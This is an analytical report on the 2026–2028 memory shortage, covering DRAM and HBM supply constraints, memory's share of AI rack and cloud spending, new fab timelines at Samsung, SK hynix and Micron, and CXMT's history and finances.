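Makers have still relied heavily on upgrades in 2026 because they had little cleanroom space for additional lines. *Fab Tracker February 2026* (2026) lists Samsung's 1c production this year as 200,000 wafers a month, about 28% of Wang and colleagues' estimate of the company's total capacity at the end of 2026. If all those wafers replaced 1b wafers at the same yield, and Samsung used them for the same products, its output would rise by about 8%. The actual effect on conventional DRAM is smaller because Samsung also uses 1c chips in HBM4. TrendForce found that makers were also switching their lines between products less often, which saves production time.

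Upgrades add less memory than they used to. Patel, Wang and Xie estimate that DRAM density has only doubled in the past decade, compared with roughly a hundredfold increase per decade during the industry's fastest period. The capacitors now hold so little charge that small variations can cause errors.

### Limits set by tools, materials and packaging

Newer DRAM nodes depend increasingly on EUV lithography. A single EUV exposure can replace several rounds of printing and etching with older DUV tools, which saves cleanroom space. Micron first used EUV in production for its 1-gamma node and plans to use more of it, with newer machines, for the next node. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, so DRAM makers have no other supplier if deliveries are late. Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost Comparison* reports that EUV also requires a large investment and can raise manufacturing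 costs. Makers can reach some advanced nodes with DUV alone, as Micron did before 1-gamma, but the extra steps require more tools for the same number of wafers.

To convert a conventional DRAM line to HBM, a maker needs machines that etch holes for the TSVs, fill them with metal and grind the wafer thin enough to expose them. Patel, Xie and Bennett considered these tools the main bottleneck for conversions in 2025. The industry often measures HBM capacity by how many wafers its TSV lines can process.

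The next constraint is the bonder, the machine that attaches one chip to another. The connections are about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonder has to position each chip to within a few micrometres or less. Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer separately, while SK hynix forms all the joints in a stack at once, which is faster. In 2025, SK hynix depended heavily on its main supplier of bonders, the Korean company Hanmi. When SK hynix ordered machines from a competitor that year, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's fabs. Patel and colleagues estimated that within months SK hynix could have become unable to ship its most important products. SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

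A fab also needs a steady supply of blank wafers, gases and chemicals, and TrendForce lists raw materials among the reasons new lines will take time to increase output in 2027. A shortage of blank wafers reduces the output of every kind of DRAM, while a shortage of TSV tools or bonders mainly limits HBM, because a maker that cannot stack more chips can still use its wafers for conventional DRAM.

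## How much does memory add to the cost of AI accelerators and servers?

Memory makes up roughly a quarter to a third of the price of a current AI rack, counting HBM, conventional DRAM and flash. HBM for one GPU cost about $4,700 in 2026 and could cost $6,900–12,700 in 2027. Ordinary servers have no expensive GPUs, so a rise in memory prices can increase their cost by a larger percentage.

### HBM in one accelerator

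NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM4. It is already on sale, and Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in one quarter.

On November 18, TrendForce forecast that the price of HBM4 would rise from at least $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 to $3–5.50 in 2027 (장, 2026, *HBM4 가격, 내년 2배 껑충…삼성·SK AI 메모리 사업 '청신호'*). The investment firm Bernstein forecasts a higher price of $53 per gigabyte, or about $6.63 per gigabit (Zafar, *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*).

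| Price used | Price per gigabit | HBM for one GPU | HBM for 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for all HBM, 2026 | $1.67 | $3,850 | $277,000 |
| HBM4, 2026 (minimum) | $2.05 | $4,720 | $340,000 |
| HBM4, 2027, low end | $3.00 | $6,910 | $498,000 |
| SK hynix's HBM4 price for NVIDIA, per Cantor | $4.00 | $9,220 | $664,000 |
| HBM4, 2027, high end | $5.50 | $12,670 | $912,000 |
| Bernstein's forecast for 2027 | $6.63 | $15,260 | $1,099,000 |

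Morgan Stanley estimates that NVIDIA charges large cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. If NVIDIA kept that price, HBM's share of it would rise from about 9% in 2026 to between 13% and 23% in 2027.

The average HBM price fell slightly in 2026 because most contracts for that year predated the shortage, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis*. Rubin has the same 288 gigabytes of HBM as NVIDIA's previous GPU, which used the older HBM3E, so buyers are paying for faster memory rather than more of it.

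In August, TrendForce forecast that HBM contract prices could rise by 70–140% in 2027. In November, it forecast that the average price would rise by 122%, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Goldman Sachs expects increases of 100–160% at the main suppliers, according to an account of its October webinar with TrendForce. In August, UBS expected a smaller rise of 79%, TrendForce reports.

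Part of the increase in the average price comes from a shift toward newer memory. HBM4's share of shipments should grow from 31% to 51%, but at 2026 prices this would raise the average by only about 7%. Most of the increase therefore comes from higher prices within each generation, and some comes from the new HBM4E. According to TrendForce figures reported by 권, even HBM3E should cost $2.30–2.50 per gigabit in 2027, compared with an implied price of about $1.50 for older HBM in 2026.

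### The memory in a whole rack

NVIDIA originally planned 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X for each Vera Rubin rack, or about 55,300 gigabytes. Three estimates show how quickly its cost rose:

- about $160,000–177,000 at Samsung's and SK hynix's average 2025 prices for conventional DRAM, which S&P Global (2026) gives as $0.36 and $0.40 per gigabit;
- about $440,000 at the $8 per gigabyte that SemiAnalysis thinks NVIDIA paid in the first quarter of 2026;
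- about $1.2 million in a later estimate by GF Securities, a Chinese broker, which works out at $22 per gigabyte.

NVIDIA has since decided to halve the amount, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026) puts the new total at about 28 terabytes, which would cost $586,000. The HBM stays at 20.7 terabytes, so conventional DRAM would still make up more than half of the rack's memory.

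Banks' estimates for the whole rack vary, partly because they count different kinds of memory. The Wells Fargo figures come from Money Today's *Memory for just one AI server reaches '3.6 billion won'* (2026).

| Estimate | Rack | Memory | Share | Memory counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $7.8 million | $2.0 million | about 25% | probably excludes HBM |
| Wells Fargo | $8.34 million | $2.57 million | 31% | HBM and LPDDR |
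| Bernstein | $9.1 million | $3.2 million | 35% | memory and storage |

Morgan Stanley's breakdown lists the 72 GPUs at almost $4 million, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. HBM comes attached to the GPU, so that price presumably includes it. Zafar also thinks the $2 million covers only memory outside the GPUs. Bernstein objects that the estimate relies on old prices. Bernstein gets a similar total for the rack if it prices HBM4 at $16.60 per gigabyte, which is close to TrendForce's minimum for 2026.

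Wells Fargo's memory figure of $2.57 million looks high. If the original amount of LPDDR costs $1.2 million, the HBM would have to cost about $66 per gigabyte, or more than $8 per gigabit, to account for the rest. That is well above TrendForce's range for 2027, although the bank may have included a markup by NVIDIA.

With the reduced LPDDR and TrendForce's 2027 prices, the rack's HBM and LPDDR cost $1.1–1.5 million. Tom's Hardware estimates that the rack also contains about $1 million of flash. The three total $2.1–2.5 million, or 27–32% of Morgan Stanley's rack price.

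Price rises have added a smaller amount. The reduced LPDDR would have cost about $80,000–90,000 at average 2025 prices, so its price rise adds roughly $500,000. The forecast rise in HBM prices adds another $160,000–570,000 in 2027. Together, these increases make up 8–14% of the $7.8 million rack cost, not counting flash.

Memory is a much larger share of NVIDIA's costs than of the price its customers pay. A parts list reported by Digital Citizen puts a Vera Rubin Superchip, which combines two GPUs and a CPU, at $38,902, including $24,297 (62%) for memory. The memory on all 36 Superchips in the rack costs about $875,000, or 11% of what Morgan Stanley expects a cloud company to pay for it. That price also covers networking, cooling, storage and NVIDIA's profit.

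An ordinary server with 32 memory modules of 64 gigabytes each contains 1,024 DRAM chips of 16 gigabits, ignoring error correction. At the contract prices TechRadar reported, those chips cost about $8,900 in October 2025 and $49,000 in September 2026. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Vera CPU costs $5,000, so the memory in such a server can easily cost more than its processors.

### Memory's share of cloud companies' spending

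TrendForce estimates that DRAM and flash will take up 47% of large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These shares include server modules, solid-state drives, and HBM, which the companies often buy as part of an accelerator.

The 2027 figure is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's other forecasts. The firm expects cloud companies' total spending to rise by 50% in 2027. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 goes to everything except memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, of which $102 would go to memory, so spending on everything else would fall to $48.

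Spending on processors, buildings and power would therefore fall by about 9%, even though TrendForce expects shipments of AI chips to grow by 54% and shipments of servers by 21%. Sean reports a newer forecast of 60% growth in cloud spending, but even then spending on everything else would fall by about 3%. The 68% figure is probably too high unless cloud companies spend far more than TrendForce expects.

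SemiAnalysis gives a lower figure of about 30% for 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024 (Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year*). Clients doubted even that, because memory had been only 10–20% of the cost of a server's parts. SemiAnalysis replied in May that memory would exceed 30% of spending on NVIDIA systems by the end of 2026 and 40% in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *SemiAnalysis：在英伟达系统中的内存支出占比到2026年底将超过30%，并在2027年超过40%*.

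Cloud companies don't report memory spending separately, but their accounts allow a rough check. Chen (2026) reports in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter, and that NVIDIA received 26.8 cents of each dollar. If 35% of NVIDIA's share paid for memory, as in Bernstein's rack estimate, memory bought through NVIDIA took about 9 cents. Memory's total share could reach 47 cents only if it also took 38 of the remaining 73 cents, which also pay for buildings, power equipment, networks and other companies' processors.

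That would be a lot, even with the recent rush to buy server modules. SemiAnalysis's 30% estimate requires a more plausible 21 of the 73 cents. But SemiAnalysis first published it in late February, before much of this year's price increase, so the true share for 2026 is probably between 30% and 47%.

TrendForce's figure of 47% for 2026 is compatible with forecast memory revenue. At the June quarter's rate, the five companies would spend $726 billion in a year, and 47% of that is $341 billion. That would be about 41% of the $837 billion in total memory revenue that Gartner (2026) forecasts for the year.

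The same calculation for 2027 gives about $740 billion, while Gartner expects total memory revenue to pass $1 trillion. In May, TrendForce (2026) gave a more optimistic forecast of $903 billion for DRAM alone. Even so, five companies would have to buy well over half of the world's memory by value.

### Who pays for it

NVIDIA has largely protected its profits so far. Its gross margin was 74.9% in the quarter ending October 25, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). The company also reportedly plans to raise its server prices by more than 15% in early 2027.

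A 15% increase in the GPU's price would more than cover the extra cost of HBM. The table's assumptions are that a $55,000 GPU has a 75% gross margin at the 2026 HBM price, that the GPU's price rises to $63,250, and that costs other than HBM stay the same.

| HBM4 price per gigabit | Extra HBM cost per GPU | Gross profit per GPU | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.05 (before the increase) | – | $41,250 | 75% |
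| $3.00 | $2,190 | $47,310 | 75% |
| $4.00 | $4,490 | $45,010 | 71% |
| $5.50 | $7,950 | $41,550 | 66% |

NVIDIA would make more money per GPU in every case, even where its percentage margin fell. To keep a 75% margin at the highest HBM price, it would have to raise the GPU's price by $31,800, or 58%, because each extra dollar of cost would require four dollars of revenue.

Smaller chip designers are in a weaker position. Digital Today reports that, according to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA pays much less for DRAM than cloud companies do, and AMD is more exposed to price rises. At the prices Cantor heard, AMD would pay about $2,300 more than NVIDIA for 288 gigabytes of HBM4.

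Cloud companies bear most of the increase at first, because they pay NVIDIA's higher prices and also buy server modules and flash themselves. Google uses HBM in its own AI chips, called TPUs, and TrendForce expects Google's share of HBM demand to rise from 22% to 31% in 2027. Google avoids NVIDIA's markup by designing these chips, but it still pays the higher price of memory.

The effect on users of AI services is likely to be smaller and slower. A $7.8 million rack costs about $108,000 per GPU, or $2.47 an hour if the GPU runs constantly for five years. A 15% price increase adds 37 cents an hour. If, for illustration, hardware were half the cost of running a service, the provider would need to charge about 7.5% more to recover the increase.

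Providers may not pass the added cost of memory on to users. Better software could reduce the cost of an answer by more than memory raises it, and competition may force providers to accept lower profits. If providers can't get enough machines, users may face stricter usage limits or slower service rather than higher prices. A later fall in DRAM prices would reduce only the cost of new machines, because the memory in installed racks is already paid for.

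### Designs that use less memory

NVIDIA halved the LPDDR in its racks mainly because it could not get enough. TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026) estimates that the large makers can supply about 60% of the LPDDR it wants. That would be enough for only 60% of its planned racks with the original design, but for all of them and 20% more with half as much memory in each. The change could save about $600,000 per rack, but NVIDIA might still buy every chip the makers can offer.

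Chip designers are considering similar cuts to HBM. NVIDIA planned 384 gigabytes for each Rubin Ultra GPU, the successor to Rubin, but began evaluating smaller configurations in the third quarter of 2026. Money Today reports that some versions might have only 192 gigabytes. Several cloud companies are also considering using less HBM in their own chips.

The simplest way to do this is to use stacks of 8 DRAM chips instead of 12. In a GPU with eight stacks, such as Rubin, this reduces the HBM from 288 to 192 gigabytes. The cost of the HBM falls by less than a third because each stack still needs a logic chip at its base. TrendForce expects 8-high stacks to cost 10–20% more per gigabyte (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*), although it gave a premium of 5–10% at the October webinar. With a premium of 10–20%, the GPU's HBM bill falls by 20–27%.

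Smaller stacks also let makers equip 50% more GPUs with the same number of DRAM chips. 박 reports that people in the industry told Cantor that NVIDIA preferred 8-high stacks so that it could keep shipping about 15 million GPUs. HBM demand therefore won't necessarily fall, and the additional GPUs need more CPUs, which increases demand for conventional DRAM. TrendForce does not expect the smaller configurations to reverse the rise in HBM prices.

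A GPU with less HBM can also serve fewer users at once. A model with 140 gigabytes of weights leaves 148 gigabytes free on a 288-gigabyte GPU, enough for three users whose caches take up 43 gigabytes each. On a 192-gigabyte GPU, it leaves 52 gigabytes, enough for one. An operator with many such users would need more GPUs or have to move caches to the conventional DRAM beside the CPU. Cutting HBM is less of a problem for small models and short conversations, which need less memory.

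Cloud companies' switch to smaller server modules reduces demand immediately but may only postpone some of it, since a company can leave slots empty and add modules when prices fall. Buyers cannot add HBM to an accelerator later.

TrendForce also mentions chips with an AI model built permanently into the silicon. These would not need DRAM to hold the weights, but they would still need memory for users' caches. Owners could not load a new model onto them, a serious drawback when models improve every few months.

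Software can save memory on machines that companies already own. Storing each weight of a 70-billion-parameter model in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the weights from 140 gigabytes to 35. At TrendForce's 2027 HBM4 prices, the 105 gigabytes saved are worth $2,500–4,600 per copy of the model. Operators can use the freed space to serve more users or handle longer contexts, so they may still buy as much memory.

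When software reduces the memory each request needs, how much of the lost memory demand returns depends on what limits the service. Suppose memory makes up 25% of a service's cost and new software halves the amount each request needs. The cost per request falls by 12.5%. Usage would have to double to restore memory demand, which requires a demand elasticity of about 5. A lower price alone is unlikely to have such a large effect. But if a provider is turning users away because its GPUs have run out of memory, new users can fill the freed memory at once, with no change in price.

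## How long does a new fab take, and when will those outside China deliver?

A new DRAM fab takes almost three years from the start of construction to its first production wafers, and then a year or more to reach full output. Before construction, finding a site with enough power and water can take several years. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are all building new fabs, but most of the memory from them will not reach customers before 2028.

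### The stages of building a fab

The lengths below come partly from a few current projects, so they are only a rough guide.

| Stage | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Site, permits, power and water | one to six years |
| Building shell and first cleanroom | two years |
| Tool installation, test wafers and first production wafers | eight to ten months |
| Packaging, testing and customer approval | weeks to several months |
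| Ramp to full output | one to two years, or more for a large fab |

Preparing the site can take longer than any other stage. Micron chose its New York site in October 2022, was still going through the environmental review in September 2025, and broke ground in early 2026. Samsung wants to start its first fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, in 2029, one to two years earlier than planned, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026). This puts pressure on South Korea to provide power, water and a prepared site sooner, according to Wang's *Samsung targets 2029 Yongin fab opening as infrastructure timetable tightens* (2026). In June 2026, Micron blamed a shortage of skilled construction workers for slow progress across the industry.

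After contractors put up the frame, they fit out the cleanroom and connect the systems that supply power, water, gases and chemicals. The main production tools come last. Samsung's orders for P5, its next fab at Pyeongtaek, show the usual sequence. Suppliers won contracts for cleanroom parts in July 2026, piping in September and electrical work in October (박, 2026, *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동*). An order for what was probably the chemical supply system followed in December.

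Makers choose those tools long before the building is ready. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* that Samsung had almost finished selecting suppliers for P5's first line in July 2026, while the frame was still going up. The expected orders totaled more than 10 trillion won, or about $7.5 billion.

After the tools arrive, engineers connect and calibrate them, then run test wafers. A DRAM wafer spends about three months in the fab because it returns many times to the same kinds of tools. Packaging and testing add several weeks for conventional DRAM and longer for HBM, so a wafer that enters the fab in October becomes a finished product the following year.

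Large customers also test memory from a new fab before they accept it. Testing is faster if they already buy the same chip from another of the maker's fabs, and slower for HBM.

During the ramp, the maker installs more tools and raises the yield at the same time. A fab with half of its planned tools and a yield of 60% produces a third of what it will produce with all of its tools and a mature yield of 90%.

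### Which date counts as the opening?

A fab's "opening" can mean the completion of the building, the first cleanroom, the first wafer or the start of mass production. The first wafer may be only a test, and mass production can start with a small fraction of the fab's tools installed. Full capacity comes last, often years after the official opening.

Construction may start before the groundbreaking ceremony. SK hynix had already finished the foundations of its HBM packaging plant in Indiana when it held the ceremony in August 2026, according to *SK하이닉스, 미국 1호 생산기지 첫 삽…현지 패키징으로 경쟁우위 확보* (이, 2026).

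Company forecasts can also make new supply seem closer than it is. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) forecast "initial wafer output" from the first Idaho fab in mid-2027, but that doesn't indicate how much memory customers will get that year. For Tongluo, a fab Micron bought in Taiwan, the company instead forecasts "meaningful product shipments" from its 2028 financial year, which begins around September 2027.

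### SK hynix's Yongin fab, from announcement to full output

SK hynix's first fab at Yongin, Y1, is on a separate site from Samsung's. It is one of the largest projects in the industry and an example of how far apart these dates can be.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | SK hynix announces plans for Yongin |
| February 2025 | Construction of Y1 begins |
| October 2026 | SK hynix orders the first main production tools |
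| November 2026 | The frame of phase 1 is complete, and phase 1 is 86% built |
| February 2027 (planned) | The first cleanroom opens |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 (planned) | The first production wafers leave the fab |
| June 2028 (planned) | The phase 2 building is complete |
| 2029–2030 (estimate) | Y1 reaches full output |

SK hynix had hoped to start building in 2022, but land purchases, permits and a dispute over water with a neighbouring city delayed it. Construction has gone faster, and the company expects to open the first cleanroom three months earlier than it originally planned. The building is unusual because it stacks three production floors (Han, 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*).

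The opening of the cleanroom and the start of production are eight to ten months apart, according to 이 (2026) in *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*. Some reports had confused the two dates. After packaging and testing, the first chips should reach customers around the beginning of 2028, almost nine years after the announcement.

The estimate for full output assumes that phase 2 follows the same pattern as phase 1. If SK hynix needs eight to ten months after completing the building in June 2028, phase 2 will produce its first wafers in early 2029 and then take about a year to reach full output. SK hynix could shorten this timeline by opening some cleanrooms before the whole building is ready, as it is doing in phase 1.

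### The main projects

The table gives the latest dates for the three makers' most important DRAM projects. M15X is an extension of SK hynix's site at Cheongju.

| Project | Building | Tools arrive | First production wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung P5, first building | frame going up in July 2026 | May–June 2027 | 2028 |
| Samsung P5, second building | early work began in June 2026 | – | 2029 (unconfirmed) |
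| Samsung Yongin, first fab | site in preparation | – | 2029 |
| SK hynix M15X | first cleanroom opened in October 2025 | from October 2025 | 2026 |
| SK hynix Y1, phase 1 | first cleanroom due in February 2027 | from early 2027 | fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Micron Tongluo, existing fab | bought in March 2026 | 2026–2027 | 2027 |
| Micron Idaho, first fab | under construction | – | mid-2027 |
| Micron Idaho, second fab | ground preparation began by March 2026 | – | extra capacity after 2028 |
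| Micron Hiroshima, new cleanroom | begun in mid-2026 | second half of 2028 | 2029 (estimate) |

박 reports that Samsung had planned to move in P5's main tools in July and August 2027, but has discussed with its suppliers doing so two months earlier. If P5 then takes as long as Y1 to produce its first wafers, they will appear between January and April 2028. Additional wafers will come sooner from P4, the previous fab on the same site, where Samsung is still adding tools.

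Few reliable figures exist for the planned capacity of individual fabs. DoNews' *三星提前半年启动平泽P5 Fab 2晶圆厂建设*, an automatically generated news brief, puts the capacity of the second P5 building at 200,000 to 300,000 wafers a month. No stronger source confirms this, and even if it is right, the building would take years to fill.

The Tongluo fab will deliver sooner because it already has a cleanroom. Micron paid the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC $1.8 billion for the land and buildings, without production tools, according to TrendForce's *Micron’s Acquisition of PSMC’s Tongluo Fab Could Lift Global DRAM Supply Outlook* (2026). TrendForce expects the first phase to add capacity equal to more than 10% of Micron's late-2026 total by the second half of 2027. That is at least 39,000 wafers a month, based on Wang and colleagues' estimate of Micron's late-2026 capacity.

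Meaningful shipments from Tongluo should begin about 20 months after the deal became public. Micron's first Idaho fab, which it started from bare ground in September 2022, will have taken nearly five years to produce its first wafers. Other makers can copy the Tongluo deal only if someone has a suitable cleanroom to sell. Micron planned to start building a second cleanroom of similar size at Tongluo by the end of its 2026 financial year, but it will take as long as any other new building.

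Some projects aren't meant to increase wafer output. Micron describes its Hiroshima cleanroom as space for future process nodes, which often need more tools to make the same number of wafers. The cleanroom will be ready for tools about two years after groundbreaking, according to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026).

Makers also need more packaging capacity to turn additional wafers into HBM. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* that Samsung began building the plant in November 2026 and plans to start operating it in June 2028, a year earlier than scheduled. Micron expects its packaging plant in Singapore to contribute meaningfully to HBM supply in 2027.

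### Delays in the bust, haste in the boom

Recent schedule changes have mostly been to earlier dates. In September 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from Idaho in the second half of 2027, but by March 2026 it expected them in mid-2027. Samsung has brought forward its schedules for P5's tools, its first Yongin fab and the Asan packaging plant. These are still plans, and a shortage of workers, power or tools could delay them.

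The longest delays came earlier, when memory prices were low. SK hynix paused M15X in 2023 and restarted it in April 2024. Samsung stopped work on P5 in early 2024 and resumed only in November 2025. If Samsung had kept building during those 22 months, P5 might already be adding supply during the current shortage.

Samsung is trying to save time on the second P5 building by using the same design as the first. Its construction affiliate, Samsung C&T, is leaving ordinary buildings such as offices to other contractors so it can concentrate on fabs. These measures may save months, but Samsung must still build a cleanroom, install tools and process wafers.

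### How many wafers will the new fabs add?

Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated in June 2026 how much capacity each maker would add over three years. The table shows capacity in wafers per month, and its last column adds the planned increases to SemiAnalysis's estimates for the end of 2026.

| Maker | Capacity, end of 2026 | Added in 2026 | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 | Capacity, end of 2028 |
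|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 | 110,000 | 880,000 |
| SK hynix | 595,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 745,000 |
| Micron | 385,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 115,000 | 590,000 |
| Total | 1,700,000 | 105,000 | 200,000 | 315,000 | 2,215,000 |

The three makers' combined capacity would grow by 12% in 2027 and 17% in 2028. Micron's would grow fastest, by more than half in two years. Samsung, the largest maker, would add very little capacity in 2026 and most of its new wafers in 2028, which fits the dates for P5.

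Samsung's 50,000 wafers in 2027 must come almost entirely from existing buildings, since P5 is unlikely to produce anything that year. Micron's 90,000 look harder to reach. The first phase of Tongluo may provide about 40,000 of them, but the Idaho fab won't produce its first wafers until the middle of the year. Unless Micron can find room at its other sites, Idaho would have to ramp up unusually quickly to supply most of the rest by December.

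Makers can also free up space by closing other production lines. Chen (2026), in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines*, reports that Samsung has shut an old flash fab at Hwaseong and is expanding DRAM production there. Conventional DRAM capacity is expected to rise 15% by the end of 2026, according to the same article. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figure of 15,000 extra wafers, only 2% of Samsung's total, unless the 15% applies to Hwaseong alone or includes lines that Samsung has switched from HBM.

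### Why the output arrives in 2028

TrendForce expects new capacity to ramp up meaningfully only from the second half of 2027 and to contribute substantial output only in 2028. SemiAnalysis's 200,000 additional wafers in 2027 are consistent with this because they are year-end figures, and wafers started late in the year will not be finished memory by then.

In the extreme case where all 200,000 wafers a month of new capacity arrive at a steady pace between July and December 2027, average capacity for the year rises by only 50,000 wafers a month, or 3%. If each wafer spends three months in the fab, only those started by the end of September are finished in 2027, and the extra wafers raise the year's output by less than 1%. The actual increase should be higher because some of the capacity will come earlier from existing buildings, but the main effect still falls in 2028.

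HBM will also use most of the new wafers. The next table combines SemiAnalysis's capacity estimates with TrendForce's estimates of HBM's share of wafers, which rises from 22% to 30% during 2027.

| End of year | All DRAM wafers per month | HBM | Conventional DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,595,000 | 287,000 | 1,308,000 |
| 2026 | 1,700,000 | 374,000 | 1,326,000 |
| 2027 | 1,900,000 | 570,000 | 1,330,000 |

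On these figures, HBM takes 196,000 of the 200,000 wafers added in 2027, leaving only 4,000 for conventional DRAM. Because an HBM wafer produces about a third as much memory as a conventional one, 12% more wafers provide only about 5% more bits. Newer process nodes will increase bit output further, but new fabs alone would do little for buyers of server modules or PC memory in 2027.

The effect in 2028 depends on how makers divide their wafers between HBM and conventional DRAM. If HBM's share stays at 30%, conventional DRAM gains about 220,000 wafers a month, or 17%. If it rises to 40%, conventional DRAM gains none for a second year. The two firms may count capacity differently, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. The three makers are unlikely to devote many more wafers to conventional DRAM before 2028, and may not do so even then.

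### Building cleanrooms before buying tools

All three makers are now putting up buildings faster than they equip them. *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"* (정 and 황, 2026) reports that SK hynix is building the shells at Yongin and at M17, another Cheongju fab, earlier than planned, but will open their cleanrooms in stages. 박 reports that Samsung told investors in October it would secure cleanrooms early and bring in tools as demand required. Micron expected its construction spending to grow faster than its equipment spending in both its 2026 and 2027 financial years.

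A maker with an empty cleanroom can add supply in less than a year instead of about three, if tool makers can deliver, which could shorten the next shortage. The maker can also delay filling the cleanroom, because the building is a small commitment compared with the tools. If prices start falling in 2028, Samsung or SK hynix could leave floors empty and sell fewer chips than current plans imply. This makes SemiAnalysis's figures for 2028 less certain than those for 2027.

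Samsung expects the shortage to continue in 2028, and SK hynix expects it to last through 2030, according to Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). Micron said in June that supply would improve gradually in 2028, but by the autumn it expected conditions to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, as Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports. Both statements can be true if demand grows faster than supply.

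Memory makers benefit when customers believe such forecasts, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. The companies' investments are stronger evidence of what they expect. In August 2026, SK hynix's board approved 54 trillion won (about $41 billion) for M17 and a second Yongin fab, according to *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자* (권, 2026). Micron raised its planned US investment to more than $250 billion through 2035 and aims to make 40% of its DRAM there, according to *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026).

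At Y1's pace, a fab that SK hynix approved in August 2026 would not produce its first wafers until mid-2029, even if construction began immediately. Almost everything the three makers can deliver before then will come from buildings that already exist or are under construction.

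## How much capacity are Chinese makers adding, and by when?

CXMT could process about 300,000 wafers a month in mid-2026. Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect it to reach 350,000 by the end of the year and 500,000 by the end of 2028. YMTC will probably add a few tens of thousands of DRAM wafers a month over the same period. Some figures are much higher, up to 950,000 for CXMT alone, but most of that capacity would arrive after 2028, from fabs that are unfinished or don't yet exist.

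### How CXMT began

Zhu Yiming, the founder of the Chinese chip designer GigaDevice, launched CXMT in 2016 with the city government of Hefei, in eastern China. Zhu had no DRAM design, and the three large makers had built up patents over four decades. CXMT got around these obstacles by using technology from Qimonda, a German maker that went bankrupt in 2009. A patent company called Polaris had bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications for some €30 million, and in December 2019 it licensed many of them to CXMT. CXMT's leaders have said they also obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

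The most valuable part was a cell design that places the transistor's control line in a trench, which makes the cell smaller and reduces leakage. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron use the same basic design today.

CXMT also needed people who could turn a design into a working production line. It recruited Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Siemens, Infineon and Qimonda, and Ping Er-xuan, who had worked at Micron and the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials. Others came from Taiwan and South Korea. South Korean prosecutors have accused former Samsung staff of passing Samsung's technology to CXMT.

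Hefei's state investment funds provided 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the project's first phase, according to Wang and colleagues. 中国电子报 (2026) puts the total planned investment in the Hefei base at 150 billion yuan, or about $22 billion. The city's funds had no deadline for making a return. CXMT lost 7.1 billion yuan in 2024, according to 苏 (2026) in *长鑫科技重启 IPO*. It made its first annual profit in 2025, but still had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan.

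It is unclear how much influence the state now has over CXMT. CXMT's reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025) describes three periods: control by its private founders, then control by Hefei's state-assets body, then no controlling owner. Wang and colleagues doubt that CXMT now has no controlling owner, because state funds together still hold well over 30% of the shares. State owners might want CXMT to keep expanding in a downturn, when a private company would stop.

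### From public money to its own profits

CXMT can now pay for much of its expansion itself. A modern DRAM fab typically costs well over $10 billion. Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026) reports that CXMT earned 77.6 billion yuan ($11.6 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than twice the losses it had accumulated in a decade. A year earlier it had lost 2.3 billion yuan. According to 华尔街见闻, the company expects a profit of 131–132.5 billion yuan (roughly $19.5 billion) for the first nine months of 2026.

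CXMT's share listing in July 2026 raised 57.9 billion yuan, about $8.6 billion, according to TechNews' *中國記憶體擴產推進，業者看有效產能釋出仍需時間* (2026). The company then sold additional shares, which brought the proceeds after costs to 66.3 billion yuan, less than it had earned in the preceding six months.

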